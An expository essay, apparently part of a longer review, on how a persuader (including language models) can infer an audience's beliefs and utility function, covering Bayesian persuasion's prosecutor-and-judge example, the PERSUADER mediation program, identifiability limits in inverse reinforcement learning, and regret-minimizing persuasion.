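# Can a persuader model what its audience wants well enough to choose how to persuade?

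## What would a persuader need to know about the person it is persuading?

Persuasion is the attempt to change what someone believes or chooses by communicating with them. Economists, psychologists and political scientists have studied it for about a century, and AI researchers since at least the 1980s. Many of their theories assume that the party who chooses what to say, the persuader, knows what the other party wants and picks its message accordingly. The person it hopes to move is the recipient. (Economists call the two the sender and the receiver.)

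In a game from *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025), a study of persuasion by language models, a persuader has to use what it knows about someone to decide which facts to tell them. The persuader wants the person to choose proposal A over its rivals, and the person lacks four facts about the proposals. Disclosing all four fails, because some of them make other proposals attractive. The persuader generally has to disclose two. If the person dislikes fast development, for example, the persuader can say that A will slow development and that C will speed it up, and leave out the rest. The paper uses "planning theory of mind" to mean the ability to use a causal model of another person's beliefs and wants to plan how to change what that person does.

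Suppose the recipient cares about development speed and public trust. She values slower development at +2 and faster development at −2, and higher trust at +3 and lower trust at −3. Plan A slows development and lowers trust, so its true score is −1. Plan C speeds up development and raises trust, so its true score is +1. At first she doesn't know what either plan does and thinks each effect is equally likely to go either way, so she scores both plans at 0. If the persuader tells her everything, she picks C. If it tells her only how the plans affect development speed, she scores A at +2 and C at −2, and picks A.

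The persuader's plan depends on guesses about what she believes, what she values and how she chooses. If she has already read about the effects on trust, the two facts about speed fill in what she was missing, and she picks C. If she liked fast development, the same two facts would also lead her to pick C. She may not add up scores at all, and instead follow a colleague or stay with the first plan she heard about. Or she may wonder why the persuader never mentioned trust, and rate A lower because of the omission.

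### Utility models and response models

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that a higher number means the recipient prefers it. The scores above are one. The numbers need not stand for pleasure or self-interest: someone who cares mostly about strangers has a utility function that ranks outcomes by how strangers fare. When the outcome is uncertain, the standard theory has people compare expected utilities, which are averages weighted by probability:

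expected utility of an action = sum over possible states of (probability of the state × utility of the action in that state)

If the recipient knows that plan A slows development, and thinks the plan has a 60% chance of lowering trust and a 40% chance of raising it, her expected utility from A is 2 + 0.6 × (−3) + 0.4 × 3 = 1.4.

A persuader with a utility model estimates the recipient's utility function and her beliefs, and works out from the two what she will do. It could instead use a response model, which predicts what a recipient will do after a given message without explaining why. Advertisers have long worked this way. In *Persuasion*, a survey of field evidence, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010) describe an advertiser named Shryer who by 1912 was putting a code in each of his classified ads so that he could count the replies each one drew. Between 1962 and 1964 the brewer Anheuser-Busch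 varied its advertising from market to market. Sales went up both where it advertised more and where it advertised less, so the firm cut its advertising in most markets, without needing a theory of what beer drinkers want. DellaVigna and Gentzkow warn that older studies of this kind often lacked proper randomisation.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow summarise many such studies with the persuasion rate, which estimates how many of the people who received a message, and were not already going to act, changed their behaviour because of it. This rate can be high even when the overall effect is small. For example, if a mailing raises turnout by 1 percentage point, but only 10% of the voters received it and 80% would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%. They do not expect the rate to be constant across settings, since it depends on the quality of the message, what the audience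 already believed and how mixed the audience was.

The main weakness of a response model is that it covers only messages and audiences like those already tried. A utility model, if it is right, also applies to offers that nobody has made yet, but it can leave out things that matter. In an experiment that DellaVigna and Gentzkow tabulate, Bertrand and colleagues varied the mailers that a South African lender sent to more than 53,000 previous clients. Adding a photograph of a woman raised loan applications from 8.5% to 9.1%. Offering an interest rate of 4.5% instead of 6.5% raised them by the same amount. A model of borrowers who care about the cost of a loan would predict the effect of the interest rate but not that of the photograph. Counting responses, as Shryer did, would detect both effects but would be little help in predicting the effect of a different picture.

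### Three kinds of strategy

What the persuader needs to know also depends on how it tries to persuade. It can choose which true information to share, as in the game with the proposals. It is then trying to change the recipient's beliefs, not her values, so it needs to know what she already believes and how a change in belief would alter her choice.

A persuader can also use framing or rhetoric to offer a new reading of facts that the recipient already has. The car-rental company Avis, which trailed Hertz in sales, advertised that "When you're only No. 2, you try harder". The slogan turned a fact that everyone could know, that Avis was second, into a reason to like it. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) model this kind of persuasion mathematically in *Using Models to Persuade*. Their persuader proposes an interpretation of data, and the recipient finds it more compelling the better it explains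 the data, but interpretations that fit better also move beliefs less. They find that a persuader with several recipients does better when it can send each one a tailored private message. This is a form of personalisation, which means adapting a message to information about the individual recipient. To do this, the persuader has to know which interpretations each recipient would accept.

The remaining strategy is to change what the recipient values. A mediator who convinces a trade union that job security should count for more than wages has changed the weights in the union's utility function, even if the facts about the contract stay the same. DellaVigna and Gentzkow draw a similar line between belief-based and preference-based models of persuasion. Real messages do not always fit neatly into one category. The photograph on the loan mailer contained no obvious information about the loan,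 but it is also hard to say that it changed what anyone wanted from a loan.

Payments and coercion don't count as persuasion here. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, call them incentives because they change what the recipient gets from an action, and use "persuasion" only for what changes beliefs. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, adds another way to influence someone, which is to make an action easier to carry out. Threats are hard to classify. A persuader who makes a threat adds a penalty for refusing, but a mediator who warns a company that its workers are ready to strike is giving it information.

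### The prosecutor and the judge

Among methods of persuasion, selecting which true information to present has the most developed mathematical theory. In "Bayesian Persuasion", Kamenica and Gentzkow asked whether a persuader can gain from this even when the recipient is perfectly rational, knows what the persuader wants, and knows how it chose its evidence. "Bayesian" means that the recipient correctly applies Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

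In their example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict a defendant, and both start from a probability of guilt of 0.3. The judge gets a utility of 1 from a correct verdict and 0 from a wrong one. If she puts the probability of guilt at *m*, convicting has an expected utility of *m* and acquitting has an expected utility of 1 − *m*, so she convicts when *m* is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and by assumption she convicts.) This 0.5 is her acceptance threshold, the lowest probability of a favourable state at which the recipient does what the persuader wants. The prosecutor gets a utility of 1 from a conviction and 0 from an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty.

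The prosecutor can choose the investigation, by deciding whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but he cannot lie about it, and the law obliges him to report the full outcome. In effect he chooses a signal policy, a rule fixed in advance for which message to send in each state of the world. The judge sees the policy before she sees the result.

A prosecutor brings 100 defendants, 30 of them guilty, before a judge who convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. If he investigates nothing, she puts each defendant's probability of guilt at 0.3 and acquits everyone. If his investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts the 30. He does best by choosing a less accurate investigation, one that reports guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows that half of these 60 reports are wrong, so each report raises her estimate to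 exactly 0.5, and she convicts all 60. That is twice as many as she would convict if she learned the whole truth, even though she understands what the prosecutor has done.

He cannot get more convictions than this. If the investigation pointed to guilt for one more innocent defendant, only 30 of 61 reports of guilt would be correct. The judge would then put the probability of guilt at about 0.49 and acquit all 61. Clearing some of the guilty would not help him either, because the reports convince the judge only if enough of the defendants they implicate are guilty.

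The same argument works for any prior probability *p* and any threshold *t*. Before the judge hears anything, the average of the beliefs she might end up with has to equal the belief she starts with; if it did not, she could predict which way the evidence would move her and ought to have moved already. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only limit that Bayes's rule places on the prosecutor. Let *q* be the chance of a conviction. In every case that ends in conviction the judge's belief is at least *t*, and in the others it is at least 0. Her average belief is therefore at least *q* × *t*. Since that average equals *p*, *q* can be no larger than *p*/*t*. The prosecutor reaches this limit by leaving the judge either certain of innocence or exactly at her threshold. If *p* is already at or above *t*, she convicts without any persuasion. So the best he can do is

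highest chance of conviction = min(1, *p*/*t*)

which for *p* = 0.3 and *t* = 0.5 gives 0.6. To get there he reports guilt for every guilty defendant, and for a share *p*(1 − *t*) / ((1 − *p*)*t*) of the innocent.

The threshold comes from the judge's utility function. If she thinks a wrongful conviction is *k* times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least *k*/(1 + *k*). With the prior still at 0.3, the prosecutor's prospects change with *k* as follows.

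| How bad a wrongful conviction is, next to a wrongful acquittal | Acceptance threshold | Innocent defendants convicted, of 70 | Highest conviction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 0.50 | 30 | 60% |
| 1.5 times as bad | 0.60 | 20 | 50% |
| 3 times as bad | 0.75 | 10 | 40% |
| 9 times as bad | 0.90 | about 3 | 33% |

With two verdicts and two possible truths, the prosecutor needs to know only one part of the judge's utility function, her threshold for convicting. It doesn't matter to him whether she fears wrongful convictions on principle or because a higher court might overturn her. But he needs to know the threshold exactly, because his best policy leaves her only just willing to convict, and an error can lead her to acquit.

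Kamenica and Gentzkow find the same pattern in selling. A consumer will buy a product if she expects it to suit her at least as well as her next best option. The seller does best to offer a trial that shows some people the product is definitely not for them and leaves everyone else just willing to buy. A car dealer who admits that a model is wrong for some drivers becomes more believable to the rest. In the model, the seller gets all the benefit consumers might have had from the purchase, provided he knows what their next best option is worth to them.

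The prosecutor's promise to report every result is a strong assumption. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend it for courts, where American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused, and for drug trials, which companies must register in advance. They also show that a persuader without this commitment can never gain more than one who has it, so min(1, *p*/*t*) is still the upper limit for a prosecutor who can hide results, as long as the judge is rational. The limit does not hold when the audience reasons badly.

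The model does not explain how the prosecutor came to know the threshold. In the working-paper version of *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009) describe their approach as "taking preferences and initial beliefs as given". The published article sketches an extension in which the recipient's preferences depend on something the persuader cannot observe, so the persuader averages its expected payoff over the possibilities. Most of the method still works, but the recipient does not necessarily end up exactly indifferent between its options. The persuader still has to assign the right probability to each possibility.

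### Programs that argue

AI researchers were working on a practical version of this problem a quarter of a century before Kamenica and Gentzkow's article. *Persuasive Argumentation in Resolution of Collective Bargaining Impasses* (Sycara-Cyranski, 1985) describes PERSUADER, a program that advised mediators in disputes between companies and trade unions. The program kept a "persuadee model", a list of the goals of the party being persuaded and their relative importance. The goals form a tree. For example, a company wants higher profits, which it can get through higher sales or lower production costs, and it can lower production costs by spending less on labour.

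For an unfamiliar company, the program started with a provisional version of this tree, based on a prototype (a typical company's goals) or on features of a similar company from an earlier case. It then argued, and revised the model when the argument failed. In Sycara's example, a textile company refuses to let seniority decide promotions and layoffs. The mediator argues that seniority improves morale and so makes the plant more efficient. The company replies that several key employees are junior and would be laid off first. This reply reveals a concern that was missing from the prototype, and the mediator recalls an earlier settlement in which a union accepted an exception for key employees in return for extra seniority for its own officers. The company agrees.

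PERSUADER could try to persuade a party by changing either how much importance the party attached to an issue or what it thought the offer was worth. Sycara sorted labour mediators' arguments into six types, from weakest to strongest: appeals to a universal principle, such as a decent standard of living; special circumstances, such as hazardous work; the usual practice in the industry; counterexamples from the party's own past contracts; self-interest; and threats. This order was only a default. An appeal to principle is stronger when the company cares about its public image, so the program had to consult its model of the recipient before choosing an argument. Sycara based the ranking on a reading of many arguments from labour mediation, and the 1985 paper contains no test of whether its goal trees matched those of real negotiators.

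Sycara's later work connected the program to utility theory. *Utility Theory in Conflict Resolution* (Sycara, 1988) uses a utility function with several attributes to judge whether a new proposal improves on one that a party has rejected, and how effective an argument would be. *Resolving Goal Conflicts via Negotiation* (Sycara) acknowledges that the parties' utilities are "not precisely known" and treats arguments as a means of changing them, so the persuader has to model something that its own arguments can change. *Dispute Mediation* (Sycara, 1990) makes clear that the negotiations were hypothetical.

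Others then gave such arguments to agents that negotiate for themselves, without a mediator. Kraus, Sycara and Evanchik (1998), in *Reaching Agreements through Argumentation*, developed a formal logic for composing and evaluating arguments and built a general negotiating agent on it. They illustrated it in Blocks World, a standard toy problem in which agents rearrange blocks. Ramchurn, Jennings and Sierra followed with what they called persuasive negotiation, in which agents argue using threats, rewards and appeals.

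In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) return to the economists' version and train one language model to persuade another in a setting modelled on the prosecutor and the judge. The persuading model's prompt contains the prior probabilities, the true state of the world, the actions open to the recipient, and the recipient's utility function, whereas PERSUADER had to infer its audience's utility function from old cases and refusals.

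## Can a person's utility function be recovered from what they say and do?

A persuader can't observe a person's utility function, so it has to infer what she believes, what she values and how she uses both to decide. Its evidence is a few of her choices, some of the reasons she gives for them, and perhaps a profile with her age, job or voting record. Several combinations of beliefs, values and ways of deciding can lead to the same behaviour, and they can require different messages.

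Suppose a patient refuses a treatment that costs 20. If she compares expected utilities, the value she puts on a cure, multiplied by the chance she gives the treatment of working, is less than 20. She might be a sceptic who values a cure at 100 but gives the treatment a 0.1 chance, which makes it worth 10 to her. Or she might be mildly ill, value a cure at 15 and give the treatment a 0.9 chance, which makes it worth 13.5. Evidence that the treatment works will persuade the sceptic once it raises her estimate above 0.2, but it cannot persuade the mildly ill patient, because even a certain cure is worth only 15 to her.

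Asking for a reason may not distinguish the two patients, since both could truthfully answer that the treatment isn't worth the money. A profile helps only to the extent that people of the same age and diagnosis resemble each other. Some patients don't multiply value by chance at all. A man who refuses whatever his brother refused will give the same answer however much he values the benefit and however likely it is.

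The persuader could lower the price until the patient accepts. This would distinguish the mildly ill patient, who will accept any price below 13.5, from the sceptic, who will accept any price below 10. But it reveals only the product of value and chance. A patient who values a cure at 20 and gives it a 0.5 chance has the same limit of 10 as the sceptic, and so does one with a value of 12.5 and a chance of 0.8. No number of price offers will separate these three while their beliefs stay the same. This is a problem of identifiability, which is whether unlimited observations of the available kind could single out one utility function. If the persuader convinced all three that the treatment works nine times in ten, their limits would become 90, 18 and 11.25, and price offers could then tell them apart.

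### Inferring goals from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores each step of a task, and a program learns behaviour that maximises its total score. The inverse problem is to infer the reward function from the behaviour. A reward function is in effect a utility function for someone who makes a series of decisions. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a reward one step away counts for 90% of the same reward now.

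Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised all the reward functions that fit a given way of behaving. They assumed that the behaviour is optimal and, in the simplest case, that the observer knows what the person does in every situation and how each action changes the situation. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, outlines the proof. If the reward depends only on the current situation, an action is optimal when the future it leads to is worth at least as much as the future after any other action:

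expected future value after the chosen action ≥ expected future value after any alternative

Each future value is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so every comparison rules out some reward functions. Usually many remain, and they always include the function that gives zero to everything, since any behaviour is optimal for someone to whom nothing matters. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and proposed rules of thumb for choosing among the candidates, such as preferring the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule produces a single answer, but the behaviour gives no reason to think it is the right one.

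Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much uncertainty about a person's reward function remains with different kinds of data. They assumed unlimited data and an observer who knows exactly how the person's rewards produce her behaviour. Even then, the observer cannot tell apart two reward functions that would produce the same data, so the task is to find every change to a reward function that leaves the data unchanged.

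| What the observer sees, without limit | What stays unknown |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in each situation | Everything except which actions are best |
| Noisy choices of action, with better actions more likely | How the reward divides between earlier and later steps, and between the possible outcomes of an action |
| Noisy comparisons between any two stretches of behaviour | Only the rewards for events that cannot happen |
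| Error-free comparisons between any two stretches of behaviour | At least the scale of the rewards, and in some tasks much more |
| Choices between gambles over whole courses of action | The scale of the rewards, some of their timing, and rewards for events that never arise |

Noisy comparisons can reveal more than error-free ones. Skalse and colleagues model noise as Boltzmann rationality, in which people make more mistakes when two options are close in value. With the noise level set to 1, someone who picks A over B 73% of the time values A one unit more than B, and someone who picks A 88% of the time values it two units more. A person who never errs would pick A every time in both cases, which shows only that she prefers it. The advantage depends on noise of exactly this form and on seeing each choice many times.

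Not knowing how reward divides between outcomes makes it hard to predict how persuasion will affect someone. Take again the patient who would pay up to 10 for a treatment that she thinks has a 0.1 chance of working. She may value a cure at 100 and a failed treatment at nothing, or she may value being treated at 10 whether or not it works. She behaves the same way in both cases as long as she believes the same odds. If a persuader convinces her that the chance is 0.9, the treatment is worth 90 to her in the first case but still only 10 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that a reward function learned under one set of odds can be almost completely wrong about what the person wants under another. Their theorem concerns real changes in the environment and requires rewards that depend on how an action turns out. The arithmetic is the same when only her beliefs change, which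 is what a persuader with evidence is trying to achieve.

### When the person's rationality is also unknown

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows the environment perfectly and knows what a person would do in every situation, but doesn't know how she turns her goals into actions. They describe the person by a reward function and a "planner", their word for whatever converts rewards into behaviour, including all her biases and mistakes.

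"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) first proves that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner, meaning a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. This is because a planner can produce the observed behaviour whatever reward function it is given. Watching the person in more situations cannot help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer can predict everything they do.

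When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs both the reward function and the planner. Any such program contains enough information to reproduce a patient's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that outputs the behaviour alone. Several absurd explanations are barely longer than that minimum. In one, she wants nothing and follows a fixed script. In another, she is perfectly rational and her only goal is to do exactly what she does. Reversing the signs of both the rewards and the planner also leaves her behaviour unchanged and adds only a few characters of code. So simplicity can't be used to distinguish a patient who wants to get well and chooses sensibly from one who wants to stay ill and always picks what serves that aim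 worst.

These results depend on the programming language, and one could design a language in which they fail. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language that can express basic operations, such as changing a sign, in short programs. They also argue that sensible explanations are longer than the absurd ones, but call this a conjecture. A sensible account of a person would have to include, for example, how much irrelevant numbers affect what she will pay, and why that effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, both within and between cultures, about which choices are irrational.

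The theorem assumes an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation, including after every possible message. Such an observer would have a complete model of her responses and could persuade her without knowing what she wants. The theorem is a much bigger problem for someone who hopes to act in her interest. It is also a problem for a persuader that has seen only some of her behaviour, because explanations that agree about her past can disagree about how she will respond to a message nobody has tried.

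People judge each other's wishes and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that did not come from observation, and call these normative assumptions. One might be that hardly anyone is trying to stay ill. A persuader that makes the same assumptions can rule out most of the absurd explanations of what its audience says and does.

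### When the model of choice is slightly wrong

The assumptions about how a recipient's preferences produce behaviour may be false, in which case the inference is called misspecified. *Human Irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a simulated person who can see only a few steps ahead, and who heads for a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond her view. An observer who assumes she is rational apart from random slips concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one. In the paper's simulations, irrationality harmed the inference far more when the observer assumed the wrong kind of irrationality than when the observer knew the kind.

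An error of one percentage point in the persuader's guess about a person's beliefs distorts the inferred value more when the probability is low. Suppose a patient will pay up to 10 for the treatment, and the persuader has to guess how likely she thinks it is to cure her. If the persuader guesses 0.50 when she thinks 0.49, it infers that she values a cure at 20, when the true figure is 20.4. If it guesses 0.02 when she thinks 0.01, it infers 500, when the true figure is 1,000.

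Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a slightly wrong model of how a person chooses can lead an observer to badly misjudge that person's rewards. Their result covers tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model of choice, any set of observations and any tolerance, there is a possible person who departs from the model by less than the tolerance in every situation, but whose inferred rewards have a squared error more than half the largest possible. To prove this, they construct a person with peculiar habits at exactly the actions in the data, and they doubt that such people are common.

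They also found conditions under which the error stays bounded. One is that the data would single out the right reward function if the model of choice were correct. The other is a smoothness condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the reward for something makes an action less attractive, raising it further cannot make that action attractive again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. When both conditions hold,

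expected squared error in the inferred rewards ≤ (2/*c*) × average gap between the model and the person's behaviour

Here *c* measures how strongly the smoothness condition holds, and the average gives most weight to the situations she is in most often. Halving the gap halves the limit on the squared error. Hong and colleagues show that the gap is at most proportional to the observer's error about how short-sighted she is, or about how she thinks the world works. But the constant of proportionality can be very large. For short-sightedness, it includes a factor of about 10,000 when her discount factor and the assumed one are both near 0.99, so the guarantee is weak for people who plan far ahead.

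Hong and colleagues' experiments were encouraging. Simulated players either crossed a grid with a goal, traps and a smaller reward, or landed a spacecraft in the game Lunar Lander. The players had biases that the observer did not know about, and smaller biases led to smaller errors in the inferred reward. Ten people then played Lunar Lander. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the observer's model came closer to how they flew, its estimate of where they were trying to land improved steadily. In each test, however, the observer already knew the rest of the reward function and had to infer only one number, the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad, which is much easier than working out what someone wants from scratch. Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation task that violates their smoothness condition, and they warn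 that relying on the bound in such a case could lead to catastrophically bad inferences.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the numerical distance between two reward functions, which can be tiny even when the two rank all courses of action in opposite orders. Their own measure is 0 when two reward functions rank all courses of action the same way and 1 when the rankings are opposite. A value near 0.5 means the two are almost unrelated.

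For the standard models of noisy choice, Skalse and Abate give an exact condition for the error to stay below a chosen limit. The person must behave just as the model would predict for someone whose reward function is within that limit of hers. Her departures from the model have to look like slightly different tastes. Many natural errors fail this test:

- If the observer's record of her behaviour is off by any amount, however small, the standard models cannot guarantee a good inference. One reason is that someone who barely cares about the outcome acts almost like someone who barely cares in the opposite direction.
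- If the observer has the discount factor slightly wrong, it may infer a reward function almost unrelated to hers. The same holds if it is slightly wrong about how actions lead to outcomes.
- If it is wrong only about how noisy her choices are, it still ranks courses of action correctly. Skalse and Abate had proved this in an earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

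A trade between now and later illustrates the result about discounting. Someone with a discount factor of 0.9 is indifferent to a trade that takes 1,000 units of reward from her now and returns 1,111 at the next step. An observer could add any number of such trades to her reward function without changing what she would do. To someone with a discount factor of 0.91, the same trade is worth about 11. If her real concerns are worth 1 or 2, an observer who gets her discount factor wrong by 0.01 can infer a reward function made up mostly of leftover value from trades that should have cancelled out.

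A reward function full of huge cancelling deals does not plausibly describe anyone, but Skalse and Abate study the worst case over all possible reward functions, where a single bad example breaks a guarantee. They acknowledge that the results may improve if the observer can exclude strange reward functions in advance without excluding the true one. Hong and colleagues' conditions exclude some of them, which is largely why the two papers sound so different. A persuader that knows a recipient's other concerns and has to estimate only one number is close to the cases where Hong and colleagues found small errors, but one that tries to reconstruct everything she cares about from her behaviour cannot rely on those results.

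### What the persuader needs, and what it can ask

Most persuaders do not need to know the whole utility function. Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity does no harm when all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same decision. A clinic that charges 20 and can prove that its treatment works needs to know only whether the patient values a cure at more than 20, so it makes no difference whether she values it at 60 or 100. If the clinic's evidence can raise her estimate of the chance that the treatment works only to 0.3, it needs to know whether she values a cure at more than about 67. A clinic that designs its evidence as the prosecutor did needs to know her value more precisely, because the lowest chance of success she will accept is 20 divided by that value. This is 0.2 if she values a cure at 100 and 0.33 if she values it at 60. If the clinic knows only a rough range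 for her value, it may have to settle for a safer message that gains it less.

The persuader can also ask the patient directly. An honest answer to "Would you pay 20 if it were certain to work?" distinguishes the sceptic from the mildly ill patient. But a patient who suspects that the clinic will base its price on her answer has a reason to understate what a cure is worth to her. Even sincere answers can be unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite survey research in which changing the order of the questions changed how people described their values.

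A persuader that can vary its messages learns more than one that only watches. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data narrows the possibilities whenever each rules out some that the other leaves open. Most of the sources they studied leave similar possibilities open when the situation stays the same, so they suggest observing people in different situations. In the treatment example, changing the price reveals the product of value and chance, and changing the evidence then reveals the value. Sycara's mediation program did something similar when it learned from the textile company's reply to an argument.

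General knowledge about people narrows the range of possible utility functions before the persuader observes anything. Most patients want to recover, dislike paying and give some weight to evidence. These assumptions are useful, but they mislead the clinic about a few patients. If the clinic considers only utility functions based on cost and health, it will misread a patient who refuses on religious grounds, and may keep offering her discounts.

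### What choices reveal when someone is already persuading

Economists have also studied what an outsider can learn by watching a recipient while someone tries to persuade her. *Revealed Persuasion* (Jakobsen, 2024) starts from Kamenica and Gentzkow's model of persuasion. The outsider never sees the persuader's messages, only how the recipient chooses from many different sets of options, or which sets she would rather choose from.

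Jakobsen proves that an outsider can sometimes recover a listener's utility function, the persuader's utility function and their shared prior belief from either the listener's advance ranking of sets of options or how often she chooses each option. The utility functions are unique except for their zero point and scale. If the outsider knows only which options she ever chooses, it can still recover both utility functions, and it can recover the prior unless she and the persuader want the same things.

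The judge from the prosecutor's example shows why extra data help. Suppose an outsider learns that she convicts 60% of defendants. That rate fits both a prior of 0.3 with a threshold of 0.5 and a prior of 0.24 with a threshold of 0.4, since *p*/*t* is 0.6 in each case. If the outsider also learns that she convicts 43% of innocent defendants, only the first pair fits, since the second would give 47%.

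The recipient's choices can also reveal how her interests relate to the persuader's. Jakobsen shows that she always welcomes more options when their interests agree completely or are completely opposed, so if she sometimes prefers fewer options, their interests must partly conflict. Her advance ranking can also show whether she understands the persuader. If she expects to do better from a set of options than she really does, she thinks the persuader's interests are closer to hers than they are.

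All of this assumes a perfectly Bayesian recipient, a shared prior, and choices from a far wider range of option sets than any real dataset contains. It also assumes that the persuader already knows the recipient's utility function. The judge's conviction rate reveals her threshold only because the prosecutor knew that threshold when he designed the investigation. A newcomer could learn it by watching an experienced persuader, but this method doesn't help the first persuader to meet her.

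*Identification and Estimation of A Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (Liao, 2020) applies a related idea to real votes. Fox News had reached about 30% of American towns by the 2000 presidential election. Liao used voting in towns without the channel to estimate what people believed about the candidates beforehand, and voting in towns with it to estimate how the channel changed those beliefs. The estimates suggest that Fox News gave voters very little information but still shifted the vote by a significant margin. To separate what voters believed from what they valued, Liao had to assume the general form of their utility functions and that they knew how the channel chose what to tell them.

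## How much does a persuader lose when its model is wrong?

The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example does best by leaving the judge only just willing to convict. If he gets her threshold wrong, how much he loses depends heavily on whether his estimate is too high or too low.

Suppose the prosecutor assumes the judge's threshold is 0.5 when it is actually 0.6. Out of 100 defendants he implicates 60, half of them guilty. Each report of guilt raises the judge's estimate to 0.5, which isn't enough, so she acquits everyone. Had he known her threshold, he could have won 50 convictions. Now suppose he assumes 0.7 when her threshold is 0.5. He implicates the 30 guilty defendants and about 13 innocent ones, so that 70% of his reports are correct. She convicts all 43, but he could have won 60 convictions.

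If the prior probability of guilt is *p* and the prosecutor's reports of guilt raise the judge's belief to *b*, he wins a share *p*/*b* of the cases when *b* is at or above her threshold, and none when it is below. A small error therefore loses him far more convictions if he aims too low than if he aims too high. With a prior of 0.3 and a true threshold of 0.5, he loses about one conviction in every 100 cases by aiming at 0.51, and all 60 by aiming at 0.49.

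A prosecutor who is unsure of the threshold should usually aim above his best guess. Suppose he thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. If he aims at 0.5, he wins 60 convictions half the time and none the other half, an average of 30. If he aims at 0.6, he always wins 50. But guarding against every possibility can lose more convictions than it saves. If the threshold has a 90% chance of being 0.5 and a 10% chance of being 0.9, aiming at 0.5 wins 54 convictions on average, while aiming at 0.9 wins 33.

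The judge benefits from his caution. When he knows that her threshold is 0.5, she gets 70 of 100 verdicts right, no more than if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation. If he aims at 0.6 to be safe, he implicates 20 innocent defendants instead of 30, and she gets 80 right.

### Worst-case utility and regret

To work out those averages, the prosecutor needs a probability for each threshold. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion*, point out that someone who doesn't know the recipient's utility function may not know these probabilities either, and that relying on them creates the same fragility, because they can be wrong too. They look for policies that do tolerably well whatever the recipient wants.

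One such approach is to maximise worst-case utility by choosing the policy whose lowest possible payoff is highest. If the prosecutor knows that the threshold lies between 0.4 and 0.6, he should aim at 0.6. If he knows only that the judge will convict when she is certain of guilt, he should reveal the whole truth, which wins 30 convictions whatever her threshold. If he knows nothing about her, this approach doesn't help him choose, because she might never convict anyone and so every policy has a worst case of zero.

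Another approach, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, is to minimize the largest possible regret. Regret is the difference between what the persuader could have gained if it had known the recipient's utility function and what it did gain. The persuader finds the largest regret each policy could lead to and picks the policy with the smallest. A judge who never convicts causes no regret, because the persuader would have gained nothing more by knowing her utility function.

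By this standard, revealing the whole truth is a poor policy. A judge with a threshold of 0.3 or less would have convicted all 100 defendants without any investigation, so a prosecutor who wins only 30 convictions has a regret of 0.7. If he aims at a threshold of 0.6 instead, his largest regret is 0.5. He wins 50 convictions from the judge who would have convicted all 100, and none from a judge whose threshold is just above 0.6, when almost 50 were possible. No other single target does better, but he can reduce his largest regret by mixing several.

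### The smallest possible regret with two states

Let *G*(*t*) be the probability that a message leaves the judge's belief at or above *t*. If her threshold is *t*, then *G*(*t*) is the conviction rate. The area under *G* between 0 and 1 equals her average belief, which must equal the prior *p*. Because this area is fixed, the prosecutor can raise the conviction rate at some thresholds only by lowering it at others.

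Had he known the threshold, he would have won min(1, *p*/*t*). To keep his regret at or below *r* for every threshold, he needs

*G*(*t*) ≥ min(1, *p*/*t*) − *r*

wherever the right-hand side is positive. He can manage this only if the area under these required rates is no more than *p*.

If *r* is at least *p*, the required rate reaches zero at *t* = *p*/*r*. Thresholds up to *p* contribute an area of *p*(1 − *r*), and thresholds from *p* to *p*/*r* contribute the integral of *p*/*t* − *r*, which is *p* ln(1/*r*) − *p* + *pr*. The total is *p* ln(1/*r*), which is at most *p* exactly when *r* is at least 1/*e*, or about 0.37.

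If *r* is smaller than *p*, the required rate stays positive all the way to *t* = 1. The total area is then *p* + *p* ln(1/*p*) − *r*, which is no more than *p* when *r* is at least −*p* ln *p*. Putting the two cases together:

smallest worst-case regret = 1/*e* if *p* ≤ 1/*e*, and −*p* ln *p* if *p* > 1/*e*

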